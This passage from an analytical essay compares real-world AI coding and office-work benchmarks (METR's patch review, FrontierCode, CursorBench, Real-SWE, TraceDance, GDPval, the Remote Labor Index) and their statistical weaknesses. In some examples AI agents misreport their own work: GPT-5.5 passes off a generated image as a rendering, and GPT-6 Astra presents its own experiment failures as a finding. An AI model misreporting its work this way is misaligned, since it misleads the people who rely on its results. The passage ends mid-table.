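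METR assumed that patches that fail the tests are unacceptable. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. Maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of those tasks. A month earlier, OpenAI had found that at least 16% of all tasks in Verified were materially faulty, mostly because their tests rejected correct solutions.

Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI and METR chose their samples. OpenAI audited tasks that its model o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most common. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and all belonged to three of the twelve projects. The patches weren't a random sample, and these three projects may have fewer faulty tests than the others.

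Another difference is that OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted failed patches that were good enough to merge. These counts can differ because a patch for a task with a faulty test may still be wrong, and a maintainer may reject a correct patch for being too untidy.

A rough calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. METR's five models failed about 42% of their tasks on average. If 16% of the tasks were faulty and the models failed all of them, faulty tests affected 38% of their failures. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If they accepted the same share of patches that failed faulty tests, about 15% of all failed patches would be acceptable. METR's figure was one in 27, or 4%, but with so few cases the 95% interval extends to 19%. With Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are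 flawed, the same calculation gives 5% to 9%, which is closer to METR's figure.

If 15% is right, METR's assumption made the models' merge rates look too low. Correcting for this would reduce the gap from 24 points to about 15.

### Merge decisions outside an experiment

Real merge decisions are another possible, and much larger, source of data. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub and found that projects merged 71% of them. This rate isn't comparable with the much lower unadjusted rates in METR's study, because agents on GitHub can revise their work after feedback and many projects have less demanding standards than scikit-learn.

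Whether a project merges a patch also depends on who submitted it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 patches that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Projects merged 31% to 37% of these patches when the agent had little or no record of success in that project, and 70% when it had a good record. Patches that came with tests were no more likely to be merged. METR avoided the submitter's influence by hiding the source of each patch, which is a good reason to prefer an arranged review to the record of real merges.

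Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes to see whether they worked as described. Eighteen did, and three delivered less than described. The other nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix after merging. There were few signs at merge time of which ones would need fixing, so maintainers could easily have missed the problems.

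### FrontierCode: writing down what a maintainer would require

METR had to pay maintainers to review every patch, which makes testing new models expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers write down their requirements once, so that software can apply them to any number of patches. The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

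More than 20 maintainers prepared the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, which come from 36 open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Some tasks combine several related pull requests and others come from informal requests, so the material is only partly natural.

The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The model also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, but has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

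Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the patch. Some criteria are *blocking*, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

The criteria go beyond ordinary tests. One kind checks that the model's own tests fail on the original code, which still has the bug. Another limits which files the patch may change and by how much. A language model judges qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the tests when a correct solution uses different function names from the reference, which should prevent the kind of false rejection that `get_annotation` caused in SWE-bench Verified.

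To check a rubric, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe this once as a reduction in false acceptances and elsewhere as a reduction in all grading errors, so it's unclear which they measured.

One task shows how strict the criteria can be. It required adding a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project to print every warning to the standard error stream. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the stream. The user would see the same message either way. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. This failed a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero.

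A maintainer could reasonably ask for this change, but METR's 68% suggests that another maintainer of the same project might have accepted the patch. A written rubric applies one person's decision consistently but doesn't make other maintainers more likely to agree with it. To test their agreement, other maintainers could review a sample of passing and failing patches without seeing the scores.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. If Cognition used models' failures to decide which tasks were hardest, tasks with unfair criteria would also tend to be in the hardest set.

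### References that differ from the merged fix

Cognition released a second version of FrontierCode in October 2026. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's own fix in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0.

These percentages aren't error rates, since a maintainer may have changed a reference because the task combined several pull requests, or only to make the code neater. The rise may also come from closer checking and from the new security tasks, where small details matter more. But Cognition says its checks frequently found subtle edge cases in solutions taken from the projects. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

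A merged fix is therefore evidence that somebody found the code acceptable at the time, but weak evidence that it is correct in every case. How much this matters depends on how a benchmark uses the fix. SWE-bench relies on the project's tests. If the developers overlooked an edge case, their tests probably don't cover it either, so SWE-bench will accept other patches that make the same mistake. A mistake in the merged fix causes correct patches to be rejected only if the tests require the mistaken behaviour. The risk of rejecting correct answers is greater in translation and proofreading, where metrics often compare answers directly with the reference.

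Correcting the reference also raises the standard, so some fixes that projects merged might score zero on FrontierCode. Cognition could check this by scoring the projects' own fixes with its rubrics, much as METR had maintainers review the 47 human patches. Readers could then compare the models' scores with those of the merged fixes.

### Wider gaps between models in version 2.0

Cognition published scores for eight models on version 2.0 and the previous version, 1.1:

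| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0. Someone choosing between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 would see a modest difference on the older version and a very large one on the newer version.

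Several changes could have caused this. On average, the new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and 67% more files. There are 43% more blocking criteria, and more emphasis on *thoroughness*, which means handling what the request implies but doesn't mention. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program, the model may also have to find the same bug in a similar part.

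The extra blocking criteria may also cause more false rejections. As a hypothetical example, suppose a task has ten blocking criteria and each wrongly fails an acceptable patch 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, 82% of acceptable patches pass all ten criteria. With 14 criteria, only 75% pass. A rubric that gives zero for any blocking failure therefore needs very accurate criteria.

Results on another benchmark suggest that much of the wider gap is real. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on FrontierCode 1.1 but by 36 points on Terminal-Bench 4, a difficult test of command-line work. FrontierCode 1.1 probably understated the difference between these models.

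Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells Devin and SWE-2 is its own model. In September 2026, it promoted SWE-2 as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost. On version 2.0, released seven weeks later, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models.

The drop is not clear evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. Cognition also published the less flattering result itself. But it chooses the tasks and approves the criteria, and it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't readily check its rubrics for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the scores on an independent site but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't a separate test of the models.

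## Private workflow data: CursorBench, Real-SWE and deployment records

A company whose engineers use coding agents every day can build a benchmark from their requests and finished code. Nobody outside the company has seen this material, so there is little risk that other developers' models have memorised the fixes, as happened with SWE-bench. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, created its internal benchmark, CursorBench, this way.

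### How a request becomes a task

Programmers have long used a command called "git blame" to see who last changed each line of a program. Cursor Blame extends it to AI. According to Cursor, it shows which lines came from an agent, which model wrote them, and which conversation produced them. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an essay about CursorBench, describes how the company uses this record:

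1. An engineer at Cursor asks the agent for something during ordinary work and later submits the resulting code.
2. Cursor Blame links the submitted code back to the request.
3. The team cleans up the pair. The request becomes the task, and the submitted code becomes the reference.
4. An AI agent grades other models' attempts and can accept solutions that differ from the reference.

Cursor refreshes the tasks every two or three months.

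CursorBench requests are shorter than those in public benchmarks but require larger code changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 390 characters per request, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

In one task, an engineer complained that a scoring job had reported "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer pointed to 35 lines of code and some production logs. The logs contained unrelated warnings, and the fault was in a tool that translates the code into an older form of JavaScript. After translation, the error from a failed attempt stayed in memory and reappeared at the end. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with the Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt, mentions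 an even shorter request, which consisted of the error trace from a crash followed by the word "fix".

SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements to vague issues, while CursorBench leaves its requests vague, so its grader has to judge whether a model understood what the engineer wanted. The report's description of CursorBench doesn't include the grader's error rates or the number of tasks, so readers can't estimate the noise ceiling.

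Tracing tasks back from submitted code also means the benchmark probably has too few tasks that earlier agents failed, because if the engineer gave up, there is no code to trace. The engineer may also have corrected the agent several times before submitting the code, while a tested model starts with only the initial request. Because an agent wrote much of the reference code, a grader that relies on it may favour similar models, just as post-edited reference translations favour the engine that produced the draft.

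### Scores from different versions

The table shows the best score on each of four versions of CursorBench. The first score comes from the Composer 2 report, the second from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, and the others from Cursor's leaderboard.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | March | GPT-5.4 | 63.9% |
| 3.1 | May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% |
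| 4.0 | early November | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.8% |
| 4.1 | start of December | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.4% |

By mid-November, the best score on version 4.0 had reached 60.4%, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026).

CursorBench scores from different versions are not directly comparable because the test changed. Plotted as one line, they would make coding models appear to have barely improved since March. Version 3.0 consisted of editing, reorganising and repairing code. Later versions added planning, code review, following instructions and using advanced tools, and version 4.0 added long projects. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on version 3.1 and 27.7% on version 4.0. Anthropic reports 72.9% for Claude Fable 5 without naming the version. That is higher than any score on the current leaderboard, including that of the newer Fable 5.2.

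Even small revisions to CursorBench can change scores and rankings. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time. The 4.0 and 4.1 leaderboards share 37 set-ups, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. Their score changes ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 3.6. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort was 2.6 points behind Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort on version 4.0 and 2.1 points ahead on version 4.1. All eight models on both leaderboards lost points at low effort, while most held steady or gained at their highest setting, perhaps because the slowest runs benefited from the extra time.

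CursorBench scores are safer to compare within one version than across versions. On version 4.0, at maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.8% and its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 46.6% on the same tasks. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance.

### The model or Cursor's agent

CursorBench runs every model inside Cursor's own agent, which controls what tools the model has and which parts of the code it is given. As with SWE-bench, the agent can greatly affect scores. The essay on CursorBench cites a test by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor in which Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on another benchmark rose from 42% to 78% with different agent software.

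This is a particular problem for judging Cursor's own models, because Cursor trains them inside the same agent. It made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on coding tasks that resemble real Cursor sessions. In Cursor's tests, the extra training raised the score by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Kimi's developer reports a higher SWE-bench Multilingual score for K2.5 from its own set-up, which would reduce the gain on that benchmark to 0.7 points.

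The larger gain on CursorBench could mean that Composer 2 got better at real programming in ways that public benchmarks don't measure. It could also mean that Composer 2 adapted to Cursor's tools, code and grader. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly by measuring how well candidate models predicted its internal code, and some of the benchmark's tasks come from that code. This gives Cursor's models an advantage over other developers' models, though it is not the same as training on the answers.

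The next model, Composer 2.5, shows a similar pattern. It came third on several independent coding tests but led on CursorBench when every model used its default settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a newsletter article. Its later fall to 27.7% may mean that Cursor had fitted it to the older tasks, but other models of its generation could have fallen just as far.

Cursor also compares the benchmark's rankings with measures of how developers respond to each model in the live product. This helps check whether the benchmark tracks what users like, but users can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A larger follow-up found no statistically significant effect on speed.

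### Real-SWE: ten tasks from licensed code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes a test built on private code licensed from other companies. The sources include an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users and a finance company that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt no matter which business they buy from. The agent has to apply these rules, keep issuing invoices when the tax service rejects an address, and report each sale once the invoice is paid. It works with simulated versions of the tax service and the company's ledger.

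Specific Labs presents the tasks as work that engineers at these companies do. The code is naturalistic, but the environment and the grader were built for the test. Somebody also adapted at least part of the billing request, since its instructions include the addresses of the simulated services.

Specific Labs paired each of eight models with an agent program and ran each pair eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

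Each model's score therefore comes from 80 runs but only ten tasks. Repeating a task shows how reliably a model solves that task, but not how it would do on others. With n tasks and k runs of each, the uncertainty about performance on similar tasks is

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk),

where B measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. For a score of 38.8%, B and W add up to about 0.24, but the standard error depends on how they divide:

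| How success varies | Standard error, 8 runs per task | Standard error, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks are equally hard | 5.4 points | 0 points |
| Half the variance is between tasks | 11.6 points | 10.9 points |
| The model always solves a task or never does | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

In the middle case, a 95% interval would extend at least 23 points either way, and even unlimited runs of the same tasks would barely narrow it. Running 80 different tasks once each would cost about as much and reduce the standard error to 5.4 points.

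Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four runs out of 80. A task that one model always solved and the other never did would create a ten-point gap, so replacing one task could reverse their order. The Real-SWE results are stronger evidence that these ten tasks are hard for current agents than that one agent is better than another at company code.

### TraceDance: tests made from agents' mistakes

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of realistic tasks with a system that turns records of deployed agents into tests of specific bad habits. They used 252,557 sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, mostly running Doubao models. Most of the team works at ByteDance, which makes Doubao.

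A developer starts by describing a bad habit in plain language, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log. The system then works in four steps:

1. A program searches the records for signs of the habit, such as an error followed by the same command.
2. A cheap language model reads the likely cases and confirms which ones show the habit.
3. The system cuts each record just before the agent's mistake.
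4. The model under test receives everything up to the cut and writes the next turn. Three language models score it from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

The system has no reference answer and doesn't carry out the model's actions, so it can use records of work that involved private tools, which would be hard to recreate.

TraceDance fulfilled 102 of 107 requests for tests and produced 4,125 test cases. Min and colleagues had two people independently review each of 100 randomly sampled cases. Both reviewers confirmed the bad habit in 84 cases. The totals imply that only one confirmed it in 11 others and neither did in five. On the 84 confirmed cases, the automatic grader agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdicts 81% of the time, about as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other. The grader also tended to give higher scores than people did.

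Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the cases on average. Every case comes from a moment when an agent had already gone wrong, so this pass rate does not estimate how well the models behave in ordinary use. Only 38% of the failed responses, or about 28% of all responses, repeated the agent's bad habit. Most of the other failed responses avoided it but did not meet the rest of the rubric.

Grading a single turn can also penalise a sensible model that takes two turns to reach the right action. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases. Some of the models that wrote a list first might have read the error log on their next turn.

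The differences between habits are more informative than the average. Models passed 67.9% of the cases that required a correctly formed command but only 8.1% of those that required a check before proceeding. A benchmark that scores only the finished work could miss this weakness, because an agent can skip a check and still complete the task. The ranking of models is less reliable because two of the three grading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were also tested, and Opus came first.

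### OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work

A company can also measure how often agents succeed at the work people give them, without running a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported on coding agents used by the company's own research staff. An AI classifier examined their sessions to judge whether the agent had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

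OpenAI published a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its figures for tasks that agents completed without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate. But if the 25% counts only tasks done without help, as EconoTimes indicates, agents probably finished many of the other tasks with some help.

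These tasks are fully natural, since researchers needed the results. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. The figures are therefore not benchmark results, because a benchmark gives every model the same tasks.

An agent's success rate can fall even as the agent improves, if researchers start giving it harder tasks. Suppose an agent completes 50% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks it receives are routine. Its success rate is 42%. A better agent completes 60% and 20%, so researchers trust it with harder work, until half of its tasks are hard. Its success rate is 40%. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent, if researchers learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others.

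OpenAI's data show that the mix of agent work is changing. Its September report found notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the work with the 79% success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, among outside customers, the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex agent at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

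Sorting tasks by estimated length removes some of this effect, but a two-hour monitoring job is still easier for an agent than two hours of difficult programming. A shift towards monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole rise, so the agents, or the researchers' skill in using them, probably improved too. If monitoring replaced the work with the 25% success rate, its share of all tasks would have to grow by about 43 percentage points to raise the average by 23 points.

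The classifier adds uncertainty. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome in its September analysis. If 30% of sessions were unclear and the agent succeeded in 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be from 32% to 62%. Interventions are also ambiguous, since a researcher may step in because the agent is stuck or because the researcher has changed the goal. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and says success rates are complex to validate.

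### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Cursor keeps this material private mainly to avoid contamination. Specific Labs shares this concern, and its code also belongs to other businesses. Min and colleagues do not release their records, even though they removed identifying details before using them. OpenAI says it has to balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information.

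Two models can also rank differently on private tasks than on public ones. In early results from SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on public code (23.1% to 22.7%) but lower on private company code (14.9% to 17.8%). The reversal could be chance, but it is relevant to a buyer with private code.

The drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI could read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and it estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Nobody outside Cursor can find out whether CursorBench has more faults or fewer. Epoch AI lists scores for CursorBench and FrontierCode, but only repeats the ones their publishers reported.

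Commercial interests make this more serious, because Cursor sells access to the models it ranks and trains a competitor to them. Digital Applied objects to a company publishing both a benchmark and a model that the benchmark ranks. Anthropic, whose model had just set a record on CursorBench, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. Supporting rival models gives Cursor a reason to rank them accurately, and it has published poor results for its own models, such as Composer 2.5's 73rd place out of 81 set-ups on version 4.0. But even if Cursor reports results honestly, the grader could favour familiar code, or a model could have been trained to suit the test.

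Cursor could publish its grader's error rates, allow an outside audit, or release tasks when it retires them, with sensitive code removed. It has already released an obscured version of the scoring-job example. Alternatively, an organisation that doesn't sell models could run the private test, as Epoch AI has done with tasks from its own work.

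## Office and freelance work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks

Graders can run a program to see whether it works, but they have to look at a sales quote or a floor plan and decide whether it is good enough. Three benchmarks of this kind of work have given very different impressions of AI progress.

OpenAI's GDPval is the least natural of the three. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, based on their own jobs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that clients had already commissioned and paid for (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly.

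| | GDPval | RLI | Epoch AI's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240 finished freelance projects | 11 (October 2026), drawn from staff work |
| Compared with | a professional's answer | what the freelancer delivered | the standard for employees |
| Grader | professionals, who compare two outputs blind | human evaluators | people using a rubric |
| Success | better than the professional's answer, or tied | at least as good as the freelancer's work | every rubric item met |
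| First top score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |
| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 21.3% (late 2026) | 82% of rubric items (November 2026) |

### Where the tasks came from

OpenAI chose GDPval's 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picking ones in which people do much of the work on a computer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, with about five people contributing to each task. People and language models then reviewed the tasks several times and filtered out very simple ones.

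In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and prepares a quote for a possible client. It gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Real account managers write quotes like this, but in the task an expert has already picked out the relevant files, and the quote doesn't go to a real client.

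The RLI team bought old projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, paying $41 on average. Each project includes the input files and the product that the freelancer delivered. The instructions come from the client's brief, which the team checked for completeness and edited to remove identifying details. The team kept only projects that a judge could assess by looking or listening, so the benchmark is weighted heavily towards design, animation and other visual work. The freelancers had all worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. They may also have offered projects they were proud of, which would make the benchmark's projects harder than the average commission.

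Epoch AI's test began when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed all of his tasks. The larger October version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

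Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks keeps the benchmark useful for finding what AI still can't do, but it makes progress look slower. If every task counted equally, adding this one back at 100% would have raised an average score of 65% to about 68%.

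### A floor plan from brief to verdict

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how several models handled an architecture project from RLI. The client supplied 12 files, including a scanned floor plan from the land register, site photos and measurements. The brief called for a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

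In the set-up used in July 2026, an agent has up to 24 hours to do the work on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acts as a demanding client and checks the work against the brief. The first agent keeps revising until the second accepts the work or the money runs out. Human evaluators then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered.

GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, and a client couldn't have used it to move the basin and see the room again. Claude Fable 5's floor plan and 3D model were the best of the three AI versions, but the Center for AI Safety still judged them short of finished professional work.

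A judge who looked only at the picture could easily have passed GPT-5.5's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that is supposed to open the AI's work and the human professional's in the right software and decide whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge would pass four older models' projects at about the same rate as human evaluators had, which was 3.3% overall. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

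These figures imply that the judge accepted at least about 12% of GPT-5.5's inadequate projects and 11% of Opus 4.8's, even if it never rejected good work. It accepted at most about 3% of the older models' inadequate projects. A correction based on the older models would therefore have failed on the newer ones, probably because the newer models' bad work looks better. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it may be useful for choosing between them, but it greatly overstated how much work they could do.

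GDPval also has an automated grader. It agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for them.

### What counts as good enough

GDPval's graders compare a model's answer with a professional's and say which they prefer or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. The headline score usually combines wins and ties, which gives 74%.

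Readers often take 50% as the point where a model equals the professionals, but this isn't quite right when ties count as successes. If a share t of comparisons are ties and the two sides are equally good, they split the rest evenly, so the model's score is

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2.

With 14% ties, a model as good as the professionals would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above this. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval came out, scored below it, at 47.6%. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) takes the 47.6% figure from OpenAI's announcement.

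A preference doesn't tell an employer whether either answer is usable. A manager might send both back, or happily use the one that lost.

RLI's rule is closer to a commercial decision because evaluators must judge as a reasonable client would. But they still compare the AI's product with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success. The highest score an AI could realistically reach is uncertain, because another freelancer's work on the same brief might not always pass either. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Paying a second freelancer to redo a sample of the RLI projects would give a similar human baseline.

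Epoch AI compares the work with what it would require from an employee. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the rubric items, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every output at this level. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who received this report would have to find the mistake and rerun the experiment, however good the other sections were.

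Scores can differ greatly depending on whether they count rubric items or finished tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test based on long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

A simple calculation shows how this affects apparent progress. Suppose each task has 20 criteria, a model meets each of them with the same probability, and a pass requires at least 19:

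| Criteria met on average | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% |
| 82% | 10% |
| 95% | 74% |

The model improves by 17 points between the first two rows, but the pass rate barely changes. The next 13 points raise the pass rate by 64. Real criteria aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several failures, so real pass rates would rise less abruptly. But a strict pass rule will generally make progress look slow at first and then sudden, while an average over criteria makes it look steady.

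### Why one model scored 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The pass rules are too similar to explain a difference this large.

RLI's projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, compared with 7 hours for GDPval tasks. A minority of very long projects raises the RLI average, though, and Scale AI gives a median of 11.5 hours. Within RLI, length seems to have little effect on how well models do. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did about as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

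In coding, by contrast, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. METR's time horizons rely on that pattern, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit RLI. Hours aren't a good measure of commercial value either. The average RLI project cost the client about $600, or roughly $21 an hour, and Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the whole project.

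File formats are a better explanation. Most GDPval answers are text or Microsoft Office files, which models can create by writing code. RLI projects call for 3D models, technical drawings, animation and music. In the first tests, agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The test computers also ran Linux, which some standard design programs don't support. Brand and Burnham suspected that these conditions made the models look worse than they were. But the team added software and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

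RLI differs from GDPval in both realism and type of work, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from realism. A good test would be to buy finished reports and spreadsheets from freelancers and grade AI versions under RLI's rule. If models did nearly as well as on GDPval, most of the original gap would come from RLI's visual work. If they did much worse, tasks written for testing probably leave out some of what makes real commissions difficult.

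### From 6 projects to 51

When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. By mid-2026, the best score was still below 5%, and HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* said it had barely moved.

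In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The models had improved, but the new tests also added the critic and the ability to operate graphical programs, and allowed much more computing. The report doesn't include an older model tested under the new conditions, so readers can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of the new set-up.

Even the models in the July report were tested under different conditions. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have reached the limit on many projects. US export controls also interrupted its test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Fable 5 had initially attempted only 218 of the 240 projects and passed 16.1% of those. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above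 Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Its later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so it apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

The best scores on the leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, are now 21.25% (51 projects) for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% (50) for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% (43) for Fable 5.1. Each score has a 95% interval of about 5 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the rise from six projects to 51 is far too large to be chance.

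RLI's scores were near zero, so a buyer who read about it in June would have thought that AI was making almost no progress on freelance work. GDPval's scores were approaching saturation, and the same buyer could have read in February that AI was beating professionals on it. Scores so close to either end of the scale were not a good guide to the next few months.

### GDPval after its tasks became public

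The data company Mercor compared models on GDPval's 220 public tasks and on an extended version with tasks that it keeps private:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
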